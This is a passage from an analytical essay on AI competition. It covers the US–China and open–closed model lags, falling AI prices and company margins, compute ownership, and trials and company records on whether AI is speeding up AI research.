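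Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Moonshot announced it on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. The announcement date is better for comparing countries, and it puts K3.1 Pro 52 days behind Fable 5.1. That is less than the roughly three months Epoch AI allows for a new training run, even for a follower who knows exactly what to copy. The lag may have been this short because Moonshot trained K3 further instead of building a new model from scratch.

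Whether the gap has narrowed since early 2026 depends on the method, but it has not widened in any of these series. CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months in April to six in June. Each figure is based on a single model, so the timing of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's releases could account for much of the difference. On Artificial Analysis's indexes, the Chinese lag ranged from 2 to 3.5 months between April and November, without a clear trend.

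Bloomberg Intelligence found a sharper change. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Chinese models trailed US models in performance by an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, then by 9% in May and 6% in June. This gap can shrink simply because both sides are approaching the maximum score. Overall, the evidence suggests that the lag held roughly steady or narrowed slightly through 2026.

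### Open-weight and closed models

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so comparing open models with closed ones largely repeats the comparison between Chinese and American models and is not independent evidence. American open-weight models are the exception. The best of them on 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

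The gap between open and closed models was wider in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, scored models from 2023 and 2024 on four tests, with the best result on each set to 100. Meta's Llama 2, the leading open model of 2023, averaged 40, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76. DeepSeek V3, an open model released in December 2024, and GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, were less than two points apart. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which closed models pull ahead when a new kind of model arrives, and open models then close the gap.

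In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at three months, or about 7 points on its index. For January to May 2026 it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns for open software, put the gap between the best open and the best closed model at 5 points on the same index on 1 September. Because Epoch's figure is an average over several months and Mozilla's is for a single day, they don't establish that the gap shrank over the summer.

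Lags are longer on narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months, comparing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with the leading closed models in October. That is at the lower end of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated for China in May, as reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

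A company can also change this gap overnight by publishing or withholding its weights, even if no one's ability to build models has changed. Epoch AI notes that Baidu moved towards open weights after DeepSeek-R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving away from them. If the best Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, open models would fall months behind even though China's best models would not.

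### The first and second companies

The lead between companies has been much shorter than the lead between countries. The table tracks the highest score among released models on Epoch AI's index. The first three rows use Epoch's lists of reasoning models, and the rest use its lists of open and closed models.

| Company in front | Model that put it there | Released | Days until another company passed it |
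|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 70 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | still in front in late May |

OpenAI's 216 days include a near-tie with Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025. These margins are generally too small to be sure which model led. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored less than a point above the OpenAI model it passed, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each recent model spans about ten points, though some of that uncertainty probably affects all of them alike.

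Epoch AI's revisions to its index have reversed the order of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. In an earlier version, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro by 154.0 points to 152.0. In the May 2026 version, GPT-5.2 Pro is ahead by 154.2 to 153.5. By the earlier scores, OpenAI did not retake the lead in December.

Anthropic may have kept the lead for longer in the second half of 2026. On the index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5 was the first model to reach Ergo's score, in June, and Fable 5.1 was the first to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's, in September. Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368 points. A rival could have been briefly ahead between those dates. If AI-automated research had begun to favour whoever is already ahead, one company would probably stay in front release after release, but luck or a larger budget could also easily explain half a year of that.

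### What a lead in months is worth

A steady lag in months can hide a growing gap in capability, as the example based on Gan's model showed, but the gap takes time to grow. Suppose a follower stays exactly 7 months behind when the frontier's pace doubles from 1 to 2 units of capability a month. The gap grows by 1 unit a month, from 7 units to 14 over the next 7 months, because the follower spends that time repeating the leader's slower progress from before the change.

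A lag in months can also mislead in the other direction. If the gap had stayed at 7 units while the pace doubled, the lag would have fallen to three and a half months. Reporters might then write that the follower had halved the lead, even though it was just as far behind in capability.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. China's average lag of seven months equals 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. If the lag has held steady since then, the gap in capability is wider than it was in 2023, at least in points.

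For some measures, a lag in months converts to a capability gap that is easier to interpret. The evaluator METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the task length for the best closed models doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open models can. If the doubling time halved, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

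In Mozilla's fit, open models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Such extrapolations deserve little trust. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a similar trend to a precise date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

A small gap on an index can include an ability that the leader has and the follower lacks. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on a general index, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never reached the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in about half of theirs. A state that wants a decisive strategic advantage needs to be able to use such an ability before its rivals gain it. General-purpose use depends less on having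 such an ability first, because most firms can do a lot with a model that is three or even eight months old.

A steady lag is only weak evidence that advanced AI is a general-purpose technology. Despite export controls and a tenfold advantage in computing budgets, American companies had not pulled far ahead by late 2026, at least in the models they released. But Aschenbrenner's argument requires the leader to pull far ahead only after AI takes over AI research. Until then, his argument is also consistent with followers staying a few months behind.

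### Models that companies keep to themselves

Release dates reveal a lead only if companies release their models equally soon. The real lag, counted from when each side first had the ability, is

public lag + time the leader waited − time the follower waited

If a follower appears three months behind going by release dates, but the leader tested its model for four months before release and the follower for one, the real lag is six months. Raschka cautions that his figures may also understate the lag, because the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

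Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much a comparison of public models can miss. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it could build sophisticated exploits on its own. CAISI's chart of the US–China gap the following month covered only publicly released models. When CAISI included Mythos Preview in July, it scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to everyone, and 42% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 was therefore 19 points behind Mythos Preview and 19 points ahead of GLM-5.2. But GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 78%, so Mythos Preview was not far ahead of the best public models in software, though its lead in hacking may have been larger.

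Followers did not need access to a leading model to catch up with it. Writing for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building exploits without help. Restricting access to Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start of about five months.

Longer secrecy would distort the public comparisons more. If a company kept its best models for its own research, followers would have no outputs from those models to distil. The company's released models would improve slowly or not at all, and rivals would close in on them. The public gap would then narrow for a time while the real gap widened, and this is when a government would most need to know the difference. To detect this, outside evaluators would need access to internal models and to the dates on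 which companies first had them.

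## Whether advanced AI is becoming a commodity

Companies that stay only a few months behind the best models can soon sell something similar for less. If enough of them do, the capability becomes a commodity, meaning that many sellers offer it at a price near its cost. The opposite is concentration, where only a few companies can supply the capability, newcomers cannot afford to join them, and prices stay well above cost. Prices can fall in either case, because a monopolist whose costs fall may also cut its prices and still keep a large profit.

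### The price of a fixed level of capability

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of achieving a given score on three sets of test questions fell between April 2024 and November 2025. The researchers calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it used by the lowest available price. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold a year for competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold a year, but it was based on so few data points that the cost may not have fallen at all.

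Other estimates are much higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites annual price declines of 9- to 900-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to measuring the cost of a whole test instead of the price per token, since newer models use many more tokens to reach an answer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

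Most of this fall probably came from lower costs. Hosts of open-weight models compete with one another, so they have little room to charge more than the computing costs them. Yet the price of using these models fell about 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Dividing the overall declines by these figures leaves a factor of 1.2 in science and 2.5 in mathematics, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition lowering profit margins. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the effect of competition could be even smaller.

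The evidence of competition is stronger for 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, on 26 June and cut its price by 80% on 30 July. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that at the old price Luna would have lost to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Serving costs seldom fall by 80% in five weeks, so OpenAI probably either set the first price well above cost or became willing to earn very little.

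Before the price cut, Luna cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship of eleven weeks earlier, and afterward it cost one twenty-fifth as much. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 tests and lost on 14. Luna did badly at recalling details from long documents, scoring 41% to GPT-5.5's 82%.

### The premium for the newest models

The best models still cost far more. The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens, with separate prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes.

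| Model | Price set in | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | July 2026 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | June 2026 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 8 | 40 |

Fable 5.2 costs 33 to 40 times as much per token as Luna. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its price is still lower than the $10 and $50 Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1. It is also 20% below the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes an industry-wide price war. The leaders therefore compete on price at the top of the market too.

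Many buyers don't need the most capable models. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-priced models deliver 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost. That is good value for most office work, though the missing 10% may include an ability that matters in a conflict.

The price per token also understates the premium. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on their tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, while the cost of matching an old record kept falling. Setting a new record often takes a larger model that works longer on each problem, which can raise the cost of an answer faster than cheaper tokens reduce it.

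Both trends can continue together for years. Suppose a task at the limit of what AI can do costs $100 today, the cost of any fixed capability falls sevenfold a year, and the cost of working at the limit triples each year. After two years, the original task would cost about $2, and a task at the new limit would cost $900. Most users would see AI becoming nearly free, while only the richest buyers could afford the newest abilities. The data behind these rates end in November 2025, and the price cuts of 2026 may have slowed the rise in the cost of working at the limit.

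### Revenues and margins

OpenAI and Anthropic probably earn more than half of all generative AI revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, and cites an estimate of about $175 billion for all generative AI in June. Every other company that mainly develops models earned less than $1 billion a year in the latest figures, some of which date from late 2025. That comparison excludes Google because it has many other businesses.

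Neither leading company's position looks secure. Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion in July 2026, passing OpenAI's, which was just over $40 billion. Part of that gap comes from accounting, since Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy through a cloud provider and OpenAI counts only its own share. But Anthropic had been far behind and caught up within about two years, so customers were evidently willing to try another supplier.

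Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show that it took in $17 billion from July to September and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Excluding stock-based pay and charges for an employee donation scheme, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is price pressure, but it hurt Anthropic's results less than the cost of renting extra compute at short notice.

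A 15% margin is weak evidence of a competitive business, because it is calculated after the cost of developing new models. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. This spending includes research as well as serving customers, so the compute used to serve customers must have cost less than 58 cents per dollar of third-quarter revenue. Before the figures were public, PitchBook (2026) estimated that the second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was about 44%. That estimate now looks low, unless serving customers involves large costs besides compute, because compute of every kind took only 48% of revenue that quarter.

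Anthropic thus charges much more for its models than they cost to run, and spends most or all of the difference on new models, staff and other expenses. In a true commodity market, rivals would before long push the price down towards the running cost, leaving nothing to pay for the next model.

Some of the cheapest suppliers aren't covering their costs. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, spent two to three times what they earned, as Anthropic did at the time. Investors were in effect paying for part of each customer's use. These low prices are weaker evidence that AI is becoming a commodity than low prices from a profitable seller would be, because they may rise when investors' money runs out.

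### How much use goes to open-weight models

*Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a study of AI markets that CNAS published in May 2026, cites an estimate that open-weight models make up about 30% of the market and cost about 90% less than closed equivalents. If the 30% refers to use, open models would receive about 4% of the spending, because 30 units of use at a price of 0.1 bring in 3, while 70 units at a price of 1 bring in 70.

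The same contrast appears between countries. Evli, an asset manager, cites Bloomberg's finding that Chinese models' share on OpenRouter rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, so it attracts people who compare prices and switch easily. Its figures therefore probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. But China's six leading AI firms earned only about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

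Revenue understates how far open-weight models have spread, because a firm that runs Kimi or DeepSeek on its own machines may pay the developer nothing. For a general-purpose technology, the amount of use matters more than who collects the money, and open-weight models already account for a substantial share of use. Revenue matters more at the frontier, where it pays for the compute used to develop the next model.

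### Who can afford the frontier

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). On the figures above, the six Chinese firms together would earn about a fifth of that in a year, although firms with other businesses can spend more than their AI brings in. Anthropic had $895.4 billion in spending commitments by the autumn, most of it for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion.

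Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and OpenAI may not have used more than Google DeepMind. Together the five used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million, a quarter of the world total. That implies a total of about 20 million, of which the five developers used about 30%. If the top developers take a much larger share, their growth will depend on how fast the world can make chips. Epoch AI expects that this could happen within a few years.

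Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute, which would raise China's share to 7–8%. A separate estimate, based on customs records and where chips ended up, puts the United States' share at 72% and China's at about 10%.

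Chinese-made chips will not close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's production is limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for about 100 times the total output.

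American companies depend on a few suppliers too. CNAS notes that Nvidia kept 56% of its revenue as net profit in its 2025 fiscal year, about five times the average for large American companies. Rival chip designers had about a third of the market by December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of Google's own chips shipped each quarter doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But manufacturing is still a bottleneck, because most of the factories that can make the most advanced chips belong to one company, TSMC, and are in Taiwan.

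Companies that want to build new data centres face slow permits, strained power grids and a shortage of chips, according to CNAS. These limits favour companies that signed long contracts early. Latecomers pay more, as Anthropic did for short-term compute, even though computing power is much the same from one data centre to another.

### What the market structure says about the two pictures

CNAS considers several ways the market for models could develop from today's three leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

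- One company could become a monopoly, for instance because its AI learned to improve itself and a small lead kept growing.
- Followers could copy each new model so quickly that the best AI became a commodity, and the leaders might then stop paying for expensive advances.
- The market could split between a small, expensive frontier and a large market for "good enough" AI, with perhaps 80% of the performance at 10% of the price.

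Prices and revenues in 2026 best fit a split market. AI that was new a few months ago is close to a commodity. Several companies compete fiercely to sell the newest AI, but very few can afford to build it.

Supporters of the view that AI is a general-purpose technology can point to the cheap part of the market, where most firms will find all the AI they need. Microsoft (2026) argued in an open letter in August that American leadership would depend on an open ecosystem reaching every sector, not on one frontier model. Microsoft rents out computing power, so it profits when models get cheaper and people use them more. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that profits will go to hardware makers and firms that use the models rather than to model developers.

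The superweapon view holds that the advantage comes from the newest abilities and the compute to run them on a huge scale, both of which are still scarce. On this view, cheap copies of older models would show only that those models no longer provide an advantage.

The American lead in compute is weaker evidence for this picture than it first appears, because a 72% share would help the United States whether AI turned out to be a superweapon or a general-purpose technology. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that reaching the frontier first wins the race. But in the Council's *The AI Trilemma*, he also says that a country needs data centres and power to deploy AI across its economy.

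AI companies' future profit margins will be informative only if we know where they come from. *Up the Stack*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, argues that selling access to similar models is a commodity trap, and that AI companies may escape it by making it hard for business customers to leave. Profits from such lock-in would be compatible with AI being an ordinary technology, as they are with office software. The superweapon picture would be favoured if the profits came from an ability that no rival could match for a year or more.

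The delay before a new ability becomes cheap is therefore a better measure than the average price. Researchers could record when a model first performs a demanding task, such as finding and exploiting a serious software flaw, and when at least three independent companies offer the same ability at a tenth of the original price. If that delay stays at a few months as models improve, that would be evidence that advanced AI is a general-purpose technology. If the delay lengthens for hacking and AI research while ordinary office tasks keep getting cheaper, that would be evidence that advanced AI is a superweapon, even though the average price would still be falling.

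How companies divide their compute may be even more revealing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for customers in 2024 and split it about evenly in 2025. A company that expected its AI to speed up its own research enough to leave rivals behind would have reason to shift compute back to research, even if that meant turning away paying customers. If a leading developer did this for a few quarters while demand remained strong, the decision would be hard to explain if the company were simply selling a useful product in a crowded market.

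## Tests and company records of AI speeding up AI research

A company that gave up paying customers to free compute for research would be betting that AI can speed up the development of better AI. Evidence about whether AI can do this matters more than most other indicators, because self-reinforcing research is the main way a short lead could become a lasting one. Nearly all of Sytsma's simulations that ended in an extreme income gap included self-reinforcing research.

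People often conflate the claim that AI speeds up AI research with two others. The first, which is stronger, is that the speed-up compounds, so that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The second is that the speed-up widens the gap between the leader and its followers. A company could work twice as fast for years without any compounding, and speed-ups could compound at several companies at once without the leader pulling ahead. Someone who thinks AI is a general-purpose technology can easily accept that AI speeds up research, but would be surprised if the leader's advantage grew steadily.

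### The condition for compounding

Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, or all the work done on the problem so far. Suppose that AI does all the research and that compute does not limit it.

To double software efficiency, researchers must multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and the work gets done twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

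2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.8 it takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) would take 3.1 years at r = 1.2, five years at r = 1 and 12.3 years at r = 0.8.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's researchers estimated about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with an unusually complete public record of improvements, and higher values in some other fields, including computer vision. For AI software in general, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a central value of 1.2. Over that range, each doubling could take from 0.6 to 2.8 times as long as the last. The central value favours acceleration, but it is too close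 to 1 to rely on.

The condition also assumes that researchers never wait for chips, although they need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute instead matter equally, doubling only one of them multiplies research effort by √2, or about 1.4. With a fixed supply of chips, each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r is above 2. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last.

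Economists disagree about how well AI labour can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimated this from the records of four AI companies, using two versions of a model. Extra researchers readily made up for scarce compute in one version but hardly helped in the other, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists compute as one of two things that could dampen a speed-up, along with the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. Better algorithms could ease the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but experiments at the scale of the newest models would still need a lot.

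An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have too few chips for all the experiments they want to run. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, fell by 59% on Astra-class models in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity almost at once.

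### What randomised trials found

In 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

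The first trial used AI tools from early 2025, and METR began a follow-up with newer ones in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

These estimates are probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some stayed out of the trial, and others did not submit the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) reported the new data in February as part of an effort to better measure the acceleration of AI research.

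Neither trial is good evidence about the leading laboratories in late 2026, because the participants maintained ordinary software and the models were several generations old. The first trial still gives reason to distrust surveys, because people who had just finished the work were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Company records are much more recent than the trials but have no comparison group. OpenAI reported in September that the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 of AI a day, at customer prices, by mid-August. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown a lot.

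OpenAI published a second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. By then the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day. In October, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take an unaided person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

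AI's uneven abilities limit how much it speeds up research overall. If AI made half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks hardest to automate. High-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

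Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined what such a figure can mean. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and every useful piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, then even instant coding would only double the amount of useful code the engineer could produce. An eightfold rise therefore implies that AI sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code that would not have been worth writing before. Anthropic gives examples of such code, including exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs.

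Its tests of research skill are more informative than the amount of code:

- Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- In a safety research project, two people spent about a week on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
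- At 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

In the first two tests, people chose the goal and a way to score it. The third comes closer to measuring judgement, but Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. With 129 cases, each percentage also has a margin of error of about eight points. These tests are good evidence that AI can carry out well-defined research very quickly, but weaker evidence that it can decide which research to do.

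Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that their output was four times what it would have been without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) strongly criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

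### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Staff from METR, an outside reviewer, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

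Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

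METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

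Outsiders cannot check how METR reached the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's word, because METR saw the data and had the right to report that there were redactions, but less than a published analysis that others could repeat.

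The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation that fits the public scores. Anthropic may have started training its models with large amounts of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained this way. Anthropic's models show a similar change, but not until late 2025. Epoch AI likewise found that reasoning models seemed to explain the acceleration it saw in three of four measures of AI progress.

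This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation. If it is right, Anthropic got a single boost, with no new feedback. But it does not explain what METR saw in the redacted evidence, and Anthropic's researchers could have used AI to adopt the method faster. The public index alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

If METR is right about the cause, AI must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats progress as a combination of better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally for software, labour then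 has to become nine times as productive, because software progress rises only with the square root of labour. With somewhat different shares she gets a range of four to nine, and she raises her estimate to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster.

By the same reasoning, the fourfold personal speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in March would make software progress twice as fast and overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Staff have since informally reported speed-ups of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's ten, but these reports have the same weaknesses as the surveys.

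### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for the next piece of text. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

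The timing fits both AI-assisted research and a delayed success. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The break in the trend falls close to a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, used the ideas it had saved up, and then trained larger models on computing power it already had. This should be the starting assumption because it requires no change in how fast people do research. If it is right, the fall will slow once the backlog runs out, whereas compounding research would keep it going.

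Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December and made the same point about reinforcement learning. OpenAI's sample is code, so the loss could also fall faster if the newer models had simply trained on more code like it.

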